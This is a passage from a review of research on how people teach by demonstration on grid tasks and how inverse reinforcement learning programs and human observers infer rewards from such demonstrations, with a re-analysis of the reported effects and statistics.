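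Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons. Observers had to consider only two possibilities here, strong or weak, compared with eight reward functions on the coloured tiles. The difference in effectiveness between Show and Do demonstrations may also have left little room for interpretation to matter.

The number of possibilities alone does not explain the result, because each question about a coloured tile also had only two answers, safe or dangerous. How often the moves left a question open probably matters more. On the coloured tiles, a pragmatic observer could learn from a colour that the path left out. Jumpers on a board are all of one kind, so any jump is evidence about the only question, whether they are strong or weak. A round without jumps is hard to interpret, since a teacher would want to jump either way. An observer who knows he is being taught may therefore become surer of his answer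 but will seldom change it. Ho and colleagues found this pattern in their model observers and describe the lack of an effect as consistent with their simulations.

Their second reason is harder to assess. If Show demonstrations were so clear that most observers already had the right answer, the sentence could not have helped much. Observers of Do demonstrations had more room to improve, but for them the sentence was false and gave no good reason to answer differently. Neither point explains why the sentence did not raise confidence here, although it had with the coloured tiles. But confidence ratings did not reflect the large difference between Show and Do demonstrations either, so they may have been too insensitive to detect a smaller effect.

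The sentence's effect may also be the same in both experiments. Its 95% confidence interval here runs from about −0.21 to 0.19, which includes the earlier estimate of 0.13. The two estimates differ by 0.14, with a standard error of 0.12. Although the earlier estimate was barely significant and this one was close to zero, the data are consistent with the same small effect in both experiments, or with none in either.

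Another possibility is that observers recognised the teaching for themselves, as people did from movement alone in Royka and colleagues' experiments. Someone who watches the same partner return to a green tile and jump again, round after round, can easily guess why. Results from the uncertain model observer, which has to infer whether a player means to inform anybody, are consistent with this. Its belief that the player was communicating was 0.17 higher for Show than for Do demonstrations, compared with 0.09 on the coloured tiles. The human observers also had 16 rounds to notice the teaching, whereas each coloured-tile observer had seen a single path.

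If this explanation is right, the sentence should have helped people watching Show demonstrations in the first round or two, before they had seen enough to work it out, and the benefit should have faded after that. The researchers recorded the order of the rounds, so they could check this without running another experiment.

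## Algorithms learning from teaching demonstrations

The people who watched the jumper demonstrations may have worked out that their partner was teaching. A standard IRL program cannot do this, because its formula treats every demonstrator as someone just doing the task. In 2016, Ho and colleagues trained one on the coloured-tile paths to see whether it would still learn more from Show participants. Those participants expected a human partner, so they had not adapted their demonstrations to an algorithm, as people who teach one directly might.

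### Fitting weights to a path

The program was maximum-likelihood IRL, or MLIRL. It gives each kind of tile a weight, the number of points it is worth, and searches for the weights that make the observed moves most probable:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_t \log P_{\text{do}}(a_t \mid s_t, w)$$

Here *P*<sub>do</sub> is the softmax rule for someone who is only doing the task. MLIRL starts with a set of weights and calculates how a doer would play under them. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make the observed moves more probable, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The observer in the teaching equation chooses among eight reward functions, but MLIRL can assign any number to each colour. The test therefore shows whether the teaching demonstrations help a learner different from the one in the theory.

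Ho and colleagues restricted the program so that no type of tile except the goal could have a weight above zero. At the fork with two equally long routes, when λ = 1, a doer crosses the orange tile 50% of the time if its weight is 0 and 88% of the time if its weight is +2. Without the restriction, a program given a demonstration that crosses orange would therefore keep raising the tile's weight and infer that orange earns points. The restriction stops the weight at zero, which is the true value of a safe tile.

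This restriction probably helped with Show paths in particular. If someone steps back and forth between purple and blue tiles, a program designed to learn from people simply doing the task would treat those steps as collecting points from the tiles. With the restriction, the repeated steps can only push the weights towards the right answer. Ho and colleagues report the test only with the restriction, so it is unknown whether Show paths would still have been better without it.

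Dangerous colours create a different problem, because the search may not settle on their true weight. If the marker takes the white route at the fork, lowering the weight of orange improves the fit, as the probability of that route rises from 88% at −2 to more than 99% at −5. In this simple case the fit keeps improving below the true value of −2, so the final weight depends partly on when the search ends.

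The researchers measured success by the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Suppose the true weights for orange, purple and blue are −2, 0 and 0, and the program arrives at −1.5, −0.1 and −0.8. If distance has its usual straight-line meaning, it is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.95$$

Ho and colleagues conclude that MLIRL learned the true rewards better from Show paths than from Do paths. They found the same with their models' two highest-ranked demonstrations in place of human ones. But the paper shows the distances in a chart, without giving exact values or a significance test in the text. This is much weaker evidence than the results from the experiments with human observers, for which the paper gives the size of the benefit and its uncertainty.

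Distance from the true weights is also an imperfect measure of what the program has learned. A weight of −6 for orange is further from the truth than a weight of 0, but a player who believed the weight was −6 would correctly avoid orange, while one who believed it was 0 would walk straight across.

### When an expert's best move is a poor lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a demonstrator might depart from expert behaviour even when the learner expects an expert. In its game, a human and a robot earn the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Because the human shares any reward the robot earns later, she has a reason to teach it, even without a separate reward for teaching.

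In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who considers only her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behavior learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each item, she earns only 1.00, but the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 on her own turn raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

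In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A pure expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games the best joint solution departs from expert behaviour. The theorem does not imply that expert behaviour is always a poor lesson, and for most values of θ here the expert and the teacher make the same choice.

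They then simulated the problem on a grid, with one program playing the human and another playing the robot. The human program steered a marker for the first half of the session while the robot watched. The researchers then placed the robot at a random position and let it act for the second half. Rewards varied smoothly across the grid, depending on how close the marker was to several fixed points, some good and some bad.

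The expert program went to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive program chose a path τ by the rule

$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

where θ now stands for the true weights of the fixed points, and φ(τ) measures how much the path exposes the marker to each of them. The first term is the reward the path earns. The second is a penalty for differing from φ<sub>θ</sub>, the average exposure the robot would expect from a demonstrator with those rewards. The number η sets how much teaching matters, much as κ does in the belief-directed model. In the example that the paper illustrates, the instructive program visited both areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map from its path.

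Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two programs on 500 random sets of rewards, using grids with 3 and with 10 fixed points. Their main measure was regret, which is how much less the robot earned using its inferred rewards than it could have earned knowing the true ones. The instructive program had lower regret and did better on two measures of inference accuracy, with F above 962 and p < .0001 in every case. Its advantage on the two accuracy measures was larger with 3 points than with 10. An F this large indicates a very consistent advantage, although a tiny p-value is easy to obtain in a simulation because researchers can run as many cases as they like.

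The result also depended on how skilled the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to be good but imperfect. A robot that expected random moves learned nothing from them. If the robot expected perfection, the demonstrator had no way to show it which of the many reward functions with the same best path was right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users of such systems will give demonstrations designed for fast learning. The simulation cannot test this because the instructive program had information that people lack. It knew which algorithm the robot used, and the researchers tuned η in advance. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to consider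 how the robot learns. The Show participants did depart from efficient paths without knowing anything about MLIRL, but that experiment did not measure how close their demonstrations came to the best ones for teaching MLIRL.

### Which wrong assumption is safer?

Some people may teach while others only do the task, so the designer of a learning algorithm has to decide which to expect. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares all four combinations of person and learner. A literal learner assumes the person is only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes the person is teaching. The person either does the task or teaches it, assuming the learner is literal.

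Let *U* be the payoff that person and learner share, such as the accuracy of the learner's inference. With D for a doer, T for a teacher, L for a literal learner and P for a pragmatic one, the theorem says that

$$U(T,P) \ge U(T,L) \ge U(D,L) \ge U(D,P)$$

The pragmatic learner gives the best possible response to a teacher, so no other learner does better with her. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a literal learner, so she is assumed to do at least as well with it as a doer would. The literal learner gives the best possible response to a doer, so a pragmatic learner does no better with the doer. Treating a doer as a teacher therefore never gives a better result than treating a teacher as a doer. The proof holds for any game in which both sides want the same outcome, even if the teacher is imperfect, as long as she does no worse than a doer.

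The orange fork can illustrate this. Suppose orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the teacher follows the 2016 equation with α = 5. After watching one path, the learner plays a board where it can cross orange, losing 2 points if orange is dangerous, or take a detour that costs 1.5 points. These are the learner's average losses:

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
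| Person doing the task | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Person teaching | 1.00 | 0.76 |

After seeing the white route, the literal learner assigns a 64% probability to orange being dangerous, which is too low to justify the detour. The pragmatic learner assigns 98% and takes the detour. This is the right decision if the person was teaching, but too cautious if they were only doing the task.

The theorem is correct, but it is a weaker argument for literal learners than it may seem. It compares a literal learner watching a teacher with a pragmatic learner watching a doer, so both the learner and the person differ, and a designer can choose only the learner. In the example, mistaking a teacher for a doer loses 0.24 points compared with the right assumption, while mistaking a doer for a teacher loses 0.15. The pragmatic learner would therefore do better on average if more than about 40% of people were teaching.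 The theorem does show that the literal learner has the better worst case, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows how people will behave.

### The test on human paths

Milli and Dragan then tried both learners on the coloured-tile demonstrations from the second experiment of the 2016 paper. For the teacher, they used the belief-directed model from 2018, with the settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to make its paths resemble the participants' paths. Each learner updated its beliefs after every move, then guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. A guess counted as correct only if all three colours were right, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

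The literal learner with Show paths was the most accurate combination, followed by the pragmatic learner with Show paths, the literal learner with Do paths, and the pragmatic learner with Do paths. Milli and Dragan show these accuracies in a bar chart but do not state the percentages in the text. The difference between the first and last combinations was statistically significant, as expected from the theorem, but the difference between the two learners on Show paths was not.

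According to the theorem, the pragmatic learner should do best with teachers, so its failure to do so is the more surprising result. The literal learner did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so the result is best described as no benefit from pragmatic learning. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. The problem must therefore lie in how real teachers differ from the simulated ones.

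A pragmatic learner draws conclusions from finer details of the path, so it is misled more when its model of the teacher gets those details wrong. Suppose that on board xoo, where purple and blue are safe, a participant steps on purple several times, touches blue once and goes to the goal. For the literal learner, the extra purple steps are little evidence about blue, and the blue step suggests that blue is safe. The pragmatic learner also has to explain why a teacher repeated purple when she could have been showing blue. If, to use invented numbers, its model makes that repetition 50 times as likely when blue is dangerous, and the single blue step only 10 times as likely when blue is safe, it will conclude by odds of 5 to 1 that blue is dangerous. Anyone who teaches less systematically than its model assumes could mislead the learner in this way.

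Milli and Dragan suspected that some Show participants were not really teaching. The doing model fit 89.7% of Do participants better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of Show participants. In a simulation where people followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

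They also tried a model in which a person chooses each move by the teaching model with some probability and by the doing model otherwise. The best single probability for the Show group was 0.5, and the pragmatic learner was 97% accurate on simulated people with that value. With a separate probability for each person, its accuracy was again 90%. Differences between people therefore lowered its accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did. The later fits by Ho and colleagues also suggest large differences, because the standard error of κ in the Show group implies a standard deviation of about 7, more than the average of 5.31.

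Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fitted the Show paths far better than either model alone. This is hard to interpret as people switching between teaching and doing, because a single move to which a model gives almost no probability can make a whole path fit badly, and adding a small share of any other rule would fix that. The improvement may partly reflect ordinary mistakes.

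The mixtures cannot fully explain the result. With 90% accuracy, the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one in the simulations, but it did not do so with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is less affected by these departures.

Human observers gained little or nothing from the extra sentence about teaching, and Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner gained nothing detectable from correctly assuming that Show participants were teaching. Most of the benefit of teaching seems to come from the evidence in the path, which even a literal learner can use. These two results are not independent, though, because the pragmatic learner and the coloured-tile observers learned from the same demonstrations.

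The program and people may differ on Do paths. The pragmatic learner did worst on these paths, whereas human observers who wrongly believed that a doer was teaching showed no detectable loss of accuracy. People may have been less sure that they were watching a teacher when the path looked like ordinary play, while the pragmatic learner's assumption of a teacher was fixed.

### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

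Giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its accuracy on the Show paths. Milli and Dragan tested this with the mixture model, which predicted those paths much better.

They explain how this can happen with a small example. Imagine that orange is either safe or dangerous and that there are three kinds of path, A, B and C. The data contain nine demonstrations. When orange is safe, people take A twice and B once. When it is dangerous, they take B twice and C four times. Two models agree about the safe case, giving A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3, but disagree about the dangerous one:

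| If orange is dangerous | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the whole data set four times as probable as Model 2 does. But A and C reveal the answer under either model, so only B tests the inference. A learner who starts out undecided gives safe and dangerous equal probability after B under Model 1. Under Model 2 it gives dangerous a probability of 2/3, which matches the two out of three B paths that came from the dangerous case. The probability that the learner assigns to all the true answers together is (1/2)³ = 0.125 for Model 1 and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 for Model 2. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison, but its own data require 2.)

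The example works only because the learner starts with the wrong expectations. Orange is dangerous in six of the nine cases, but the learner assumes it is dangerous half the time, and Model 2's error compensates for this mistake. If the learner assumed two thirds instead, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. This mechanism cannot explain the pragmatic learner's failure in the coloured-tile experiment, because every participant demonstrated each reward function once, so equal starting probabilities were correct.

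The general point still holds, because a model can improve its predictions by getting right details that have nothing to do with the reward. A model that correctly predicts whether people turn left or right on white tiles could fit the paths much better and still be worse at identifying dangerous colours. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study more generally how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They note that the whole approach would be in trouble if small errors in the model could cause catastrophic errors in the inference, since no model of people will ever be perfect.

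Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more complex assumptions about their teachers. A simple learner might do better overall if people can predict what it will infer.

### Programs that teach other programs

Researchers can avoid the problem of modelling people by using artificial teachers. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) describes a teacher that picks each demonstration based on an IRL learner's progress. Every demonstration is a run of the best policy for the true rewards, so the teacher never makes a detour that an expert would not make. It teaches by choosing where each run begins and, when several runs are possible, which one to show. In a simple driving simulator, its learner progressed much faster than one shown demonstrations chosen at random.

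In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), the teacher changes the demonstration itself to make the goal clearer. Suppose a green and a red block lie close together, a blue block is further away, and the goal is to bring green and blue together. Moving the blue block to the green one also brings it close to the red one, so an observer can't tell which pairing is the goal. Moving the green block to the blue one instead leaves the red block behind, which shows that the goal is to pair green with blue.

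To produce such lessons, the researchers trained the teacher to achieve each goal and gave it an extra reward whenever it correctly inferred the goal from its own movements. They trained one group of learners with a similar reward for recognising their own goals, and called these learners pragmatic. Here, "pragmatic" means that a learner makes its own behaviour less ambiguous and uses it to interpret the teacher's, not that it reasons about why the teacher chose a demonstration.

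In a simulation where robot arms arranged three blocks into 35 possible configurations, pairing such a teacher and learner led to faster learning and less confusion about goals than ordinary demonstrations did, especially when demonstrations were few. The two programs had identical bodies and possible actions, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right. MLIRL had neither of these advantages when it learned from the Show participants. The result is an early example of the two methods working together under favourable conditions, but it is little evidence of whether they would work with human teachers.

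Recent methods for learning rewards still often start from expert behaviour. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to explain an expert's demonstrations with a reward function written as code, which people can read and check. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applies IRL to training language models, and its formulation also assumes samples from an expert. Such a system would treat a deliberately exaggerated example as evidence of what an expert normally does.

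*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has the robot reason about a teacher. The robot first imagines a human expert working alone, then a naive robot that learns from her, then a human who teaches that naive robot. It interprets the real person's action as if this imagined teacher had chosen it. The paper argues that, for the problems it considers, the robot needs no further levels of reasoning because these already produce the best joint behaviour.

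In the paperclip game, one round of adjustment is enough. Once the human makes one paperclip and one staple for every θ between 0.446 and 0.554, a robot that takes her teaching into account still estimates θ at 0.5 and makes 50 of each, so neither side has a reason to change. But this solution assumes that the person teaches the way the robot's model predicts, and many of the Show participants did not.

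## Grid experiments by other laboratories

The detours on the coloured tiles could be specific to Ho and colleagues' boards and instructions. Other laboratories have studied how people inform a watcher by moving something on a screen, though in most of their tasks the message is a location or a warning, not a reward function.

### Telling a partner where to go

*Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* (De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues, 2010) introduced the Tacit Communication Game to study how people communicate without a shared code such as language. Two people play on a small grid, and only the sender knows where both tokens have to end up. She has to show the receiver where to go by the way she moves her own token, which must also finish on its own target.

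The sender communicates only the location of the receiver's target. The receiver doesn't have to work out what any tile is worth, and the location is of no use to him on the next board. The game therefore resembles the 2016 experiment with three possible goals more than the one with coloured tiles. But in the 2016 experiment a literal observer could identify the goal, because the marker stopped on it. In this game, a literal observer would assume that the sender was only heading for her own target and would learn nothing about the receiver's, so the game works only if the receiver looks for a message.

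In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) analysed 23 pairs who played 80 rounds on a three-by-three board, taking turns as sender. The sender had five seconds to move. The receiver had to find the right square and, in many rounds, also turn their token the right way. The pairs succeeded in 72% of rounds on average, although a receiver guessing at random would find the right square only about one time in nine.

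Most senders marked the target square by pausing on it. To show which way the token should point, senders most often used a "wiggle", a step from the target square to a neighbouring one and back. For most pairs, a wiggle upwards meant that the receiver's triangle should point up. A few pairs used the number of wiggles to show how many times the receiver should rotate it.

In this game, the receiver learns nothing from a wiggle until he guesses what it stands for. Show participants also went back and forth on the coloured tiles, but each of those steps was evidence that a colour was safe.

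### Messages for a child

Senders also change their signals depending on who they think their partner is. Newman-Norlund, Noordzij and colleagues (2009), in *Recipient design in tacit communication*, told participants that they were playing with a child or with an adult, but the same confederate played both partners, equally well and equally fast. Participants took longer when they thought they were playing with a child, but only in the parts of the game where they communicated. Blokpoel and colleagues report that these participants initially paused longer on the receiver's target square.

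Because the two partners behaved alike, the initial difference must come from what participants believed about their partners. The difference shrank as participants gained experience, perhaps because they noticed that the supposed child understood them perfectly well. Ho and colleagues did not vary who the partner was supposed to be, so their experiments cannot show whether people adapt a demonstration to the learner. They also did not record pauses, the main signal that changed in this study.

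Blokpoel and colleagues point out that a simple habit could explain this result. A sender might start with longer pauses for children and shorten them when the partner does well, without thinking about what the partner believes. The researchers looked for better evidence in how senders reacted to mistakes.

After a receiver chose the wrong square but turned his token correctly, the sender's pause on the target became about 12% longer relative to her other stops (p = .04). After he got both the square and the direction wrong, the pause did not change significantly, but she spent about 9% less time on the neighbouring square during the wiggle (p = .03). Receivers who made both mistakes had often taken the neighbouring square for the target, and spending less time there makes that confusion less likely. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that senders were thinking about why the receiver had gone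 wrong.

The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the six tests gave significant results, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pause also became about 7% longer after double mistakes, and the difference between 7% and 12% could easily be due to chance, so senders may have followed a simple rule such as "if he chose the wrong square, pause longer". The wiggles are harder to explain with a simple rule. Senders sped them up after double mistakes but not after mistakes of direction alone, and the difference is almost three times its standard error if the rounds are treated as independent. But this comparison uses only 64 rounds.

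### Turning back when every move costs a point

Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, removed the pause. Senders moved on a four-by-four board, and the researchers replayed each path to the receiver at a constant 1.2 seconds per step. If the receiver found his or her target, both players earned 10 points minus the number of steps in the sender's path. The researchers tested two samples, of 29 and 31 pairs, and each pair played 120 rounds.

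| Sender's path | Share of messages | Receiver found the target |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the target and turns back ("enter-exit") | 64% and 55% | 87% and 88% |
| Goes back and forth along the direct route ("wiggly") | 21% and 27% | 63% and 76% |
| Passes through the target without turning back ("pass-by") | 15% and 18% | 42% and 29% |

The most popular message need not take more moves than a less informative path. Suppose the sender's own target is two squares to the right of the start, and the receiver's is directly above the square between them. Going right, up, down and right takes four moves, and so does going up, right, right and down. The second path crosses three squares on the way, any of which could be the receiver's target. The first crosses only two, and the sender has no reason to step up and come straight back except to point out the upper one. As in the three-goal experiment,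 the observer learns more from one of two equally short paths.

When the receiver's target lies on the direct route, a clear signal does lower the score. If the sender can reach her own target in two moves, passing straight through earns 8 points when the receiver understands. An extra step back and forth reduces this to 6, so it is worthwhile only if it makes him at least a third more likely to understand. In both samples, receivers understood wiggly messages more often than pass-by messages, by a margin of more than a third. The comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of message came from different boards and different senders.

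Buidze and colleagues explain these paths with a model in which the sender makes surprising moves without calculating what the receiver believes. With the average settings fitted to the first sample, the expected probability that a token continues straight ahead is 61%, compared with 14% each for turning left or right and 10% for turning back. The token is also expected to tend to move towards the sender's own target. The sender violates these expectations on her way to the receiver's target, then takes the shortest path to her own.

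This "Surprise model" was the best fit for about 80% of senders, but the formal comparison included only two other models, both simplified versions of it. The researchers also considered one model of a sender who reasons about the receiver, but they could not fit it to individual participants, so they compared it with the Surprise model using only simulated messages. As with the coloured tiles, the fits do not establish how people decide what to do.

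### The same person, with and without a message

The Tacit Communication Game has no group of senders who only do the task. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, came closer to comparing doing with showing, although their participants moved a robot's arm freely across the screen instead of stepping over tiles. Participants scored points by touching buttons as they lit up. An alarm sounded twelve times in five minutes, and each time they had to alert a partner who could see the arm but not the buttons. The partner was imaginary, and participants received no feedback on whether their signals had worked.

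In the first experiment, with 78 participants, all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, and the partner supposedly knew this. During the ten-second periods with an alarm, people spent 2.2 seconds longer in the bottom half than at other times. They made 69% of their signals entirely in that half, where there were no buttons. In the second experiment, with 77 participants, buttons covered the whole screen, so no area was free for signalling. People repeated their movements about 9.6 more times per period during alarms than at other times.

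Royka and colleagues conclude that people choose movements an observer could not mistake for the task. The use of the bottom half supports this well. The repetition is weaker evidence that people adapted to the layout, because about 85% of the signals in the first experiment also involved repeated movements, even though moving to the bottom half would have been enough there. People may repeat themselves whenever they want to be noticed.

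These results make it less likely that the back-and-forth movement on the coloured tiles was just a result of how those boards were designed. People who had never received a reaction from a partner still moved back and forth. However, the message was only "there is an alarm", so the experiments do not test whether repetition helps anyone infer a reward.

### Choosing the most informative demonstration

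Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, did ask people to teach a reward function, and compared their lessons with an algorithm's. The learner was an IRL program that assumes the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If she chooses move *a* at position *s*, then *a* must be at least as good as every alternative *b*:

$$w^{\top}(\mu_{s,a} - \mu_{s,b}) \ge 0$$

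Here the weights *w* are the points each kind of terrain is worth, and μ measures how much of each kind she can expect to cross after the move, with later steps counting for less. Each choice rules out the weights that violate this inequality. To measure what remains, the algorithm draws many sets of weights at random and calculates the share that fits every choice so far. The best demonstration leaves the smallest share. If one demonstration is not enough, the algorithm adds another by the same rule.

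Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing two dark tiles or by taking a longer route over light ones. If it crosses four light tiles, the learner can infer that the penalty for a dark tile is at least twice that for a light one. If it crosses 19, the dark penalty must be at least 9.5 times as large. When both penalties are drawn uniformly from the same range, the first demonstration leaves 25% of the possibilities and the second about 5%. The most informative starting point is therefore one where the better route is only just better. In the simulations, a learner shown demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many on one map and eight times as many on the other to do as well as a learner shown the most informative ones.

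The researchers then recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each taught one of four tasks. Participants only clicked a starting square, and the program drew the best path from there. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read that a good path shows all the types of terrain and starts where the alternatives are nearly as good. Each person earned 25 cents, with a $4 prize for whoever taught the learner best with the fewest examples.

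| What the robot had to learn | Matched the algorithm, unprompted | Matched it with guidance | Possibilities left, unprompted | Left with guidance | Left by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two goals are worth the same | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
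| One goal is worth twice as much | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of the 40 people without guidance chose the algorithm's lesson, compared with 17 of the 40 with it. Pooled across the tasks, this difference is unlikely to be chance (p < .01 by a chi-squared test). The average reduction in uncertainty was significant only for the task with expensive dark terrain. (The paper's text names the task with two equal goals instead, but its own figures give p = .07 for that one.)

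Some of the participants who succeeded unprompted understood what they were doing. One had tried "to involve as many crossroads as possible". Other participants assumed that the longest path was the most informative, or started so close to the goal that the robot had no real choice. More than half of the guided participants still did not give the best lesson.

These scores probably exaggerate how badly people teach, because they depend on a learning program that assumes perfect choices. If a light tile costs 0.1 points and a dark one costs 1, crossing 19 light tiles instead of two dark ones saves only 0.1 points. Under the program's assumption, that choice proves that a dark tile does not cost 0.9. A learner that assumes softmax choices with λ = 1 would barely distinguish the two possible costs of a dark tile. If it started at 50% for each, its confidence in the true cost would rise to only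 52.5%. It would still learn that the two terrains probably have different costs. If it started undecided between the true costs and equal costs, it would become 77% confident in the true ones. A teacher who expects the learner to allow for mistakes therefore has less reason to look for the exact point where the costs of the two routes balance.

The experiment also had no Do condition, and participants could not make detours. It measures how well people select a demonstration, whereas the coloured-tile experiment measures how they change one.

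### How good are people's signals?

Senders in the Tacit Communication Game seem to come closer to the best available message. In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) had 40 people act as receivers for four simulated senders, with 30 rounds for each. The most sophisticated sender chose its path on the assumption that the receiver would compare that path with the alternatives. Receivers found their target 78% of the time with this sender and 67% with the Surprise model. Weighting the human pairs' success rates by how often senders used each message gives about 75%, but those pairs had 120 rounds to get used to each other, so the comparison is not like for like.

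The paper describes the two simulated senders as similarly effective, which its data don't establish. It reports the p-value for the difference only as greater than .001, so the value could be below the usual threshold of .05. A Bayesian test slightly favoured a difference, by about 1.6 to 1.

The paper also describes the Surprise model's messages as the most human-like. But with average settings, the model used wiggly messages 66% of the time and enter-exit messages 33% of the time, while the sophisticated sender used enter-exit messages 83% of the time. In both samples, the percentages for people were closer to the sophisticated sender's. The Surprise model matches people better when the researchers fit its settings to each person.

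People in these tasks signal by movement in some of the same ways as the Show participants: turning back, repeating a move and choosing the clearer of two equally short paths. None of the experiments repeats the coloured-tile or jumper-tile experiments with new demonstrators. Milli and Dragan worked independently of Ho and colleagues but analysed the original paths.

The quality of the signals depends much more on the task. Senders in the Tacit Communication Game found out after every round whether they had been understood, and Blokpoel and colleagues note that such feedback had improved performance in De Ruiter and colleagues' experiments. Cakmak and Lopes's participants taught once, without feedback, and most of them failed to give the best lesson. The Show participants had no feedback from their partner either, but they had practised the learner's task before they taught. Giving this practice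 to only half of the teachers in an experiment would show how much it contributes to their demonstrations.

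## How large and how consistent the effects are

All the estimates of how much teaching changes a path on these boards, or how much it helps an observer, come from participants Ho and colleagues recruited. Their three papers contain fewer separate samples than they seem to.

### Three samples of demonstrators and two of observers

The researchers analysed demonstrations from 197 people: 59 with the three goals, 58 with the coloured tiles and 80 with the jumper tiles. Ho and colleagues reused the 464 coloured-tile demonstrations from 2016 in their 2018 paper and analysed the same 58 people again in 2021. The observers form two samples, 1,856 people for the coloured tiles and 320 for the jumper tiles. The 2018 and 2021 estimates for the coloured-tile observers are the same because they come from the same answers, so the second result does not replicate the first.

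Human observers, the MLIRL program and Milli and Dragan's two learners all learned from the same coloured-tile demonstrations, so the evidence that teaching helps a learner find out which colours are safe comes from 29 Show and 29 Do participants. If the 29 Show participants happened to be unusually good teachers, all of these tests would overstate the benefit.

Having 1,856 observers does little to reduce this risk, because the evidence about teaching grows mainly with the number of demonstrators, each of whom was in either the Show group or the Do group. Each observer does add evidence about the extra sentence, since the researchers could give it to some observers of a path and not to others. In the 2021 analysis of confidence ratings, the Show effect has 57 degrees of freedom and the effect of the extra sentence has 1,791.

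### The effects on one scale

The papers measure paths in visits, bits and jumps, and observers in log odds. A standardised difference, *d*, makes these easier to compare. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means that the average Show participant scores higher than about 84% of Do participants. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, it follows from the *t* statistic:

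$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With three goals, the analysis of variance gave F = 16.17. For two groups, F is the square of *t*, so *t* is 4.02. If the groups had 29 and 30 members, *d* is 4.02 × √(1/29 + 1/30), or 1.05. Multiplying a logistic regression coefficient β by √3/π, or 0.551, converts it approximately to *d*.

| Comparison | Reported result | Multiplier | *d* (95% interval) | Odds ratio | Change from 70% correct |
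|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrators, Show against Do** | | | | | |
| Three goals: less ambiguous entrances | t = 4.02 | 0.260 | 1.05 (0.50 to 1.59) | – | – |
| Three goals: swerves towards # | t = 2.18 | 0.260 | 0.57 (0.05 to 1.09) | – | – |
| Coloured tiles: colour entropy | t = 3.27 | 0.263 | 0.86 (0.32 to 1.40) | – | – |
| Coloured tiles: share of coloured tiles | t = 3.14 | 0.263 | 0.82 (0.29 to 1.36) | – | – |
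| Coloured tiles: revisits | t = 2.82 | 0.263 | 0.74 (0.21 to 1.27) | – | – |
| Jumper tiles: jumps per round | t = 5.22 | 0.224 | 1.17 (0.69 to 1.64) | – | – |
| Jumper tiles: share of risky jumps | β = 0.98 | 0.551 | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.80) | 2.66 | – |
| **Observers' accuracy** | | | | | |
| Coloured tiles: Show against Do path | β = 0.40 | 0.551 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 1.49 | +8 points |
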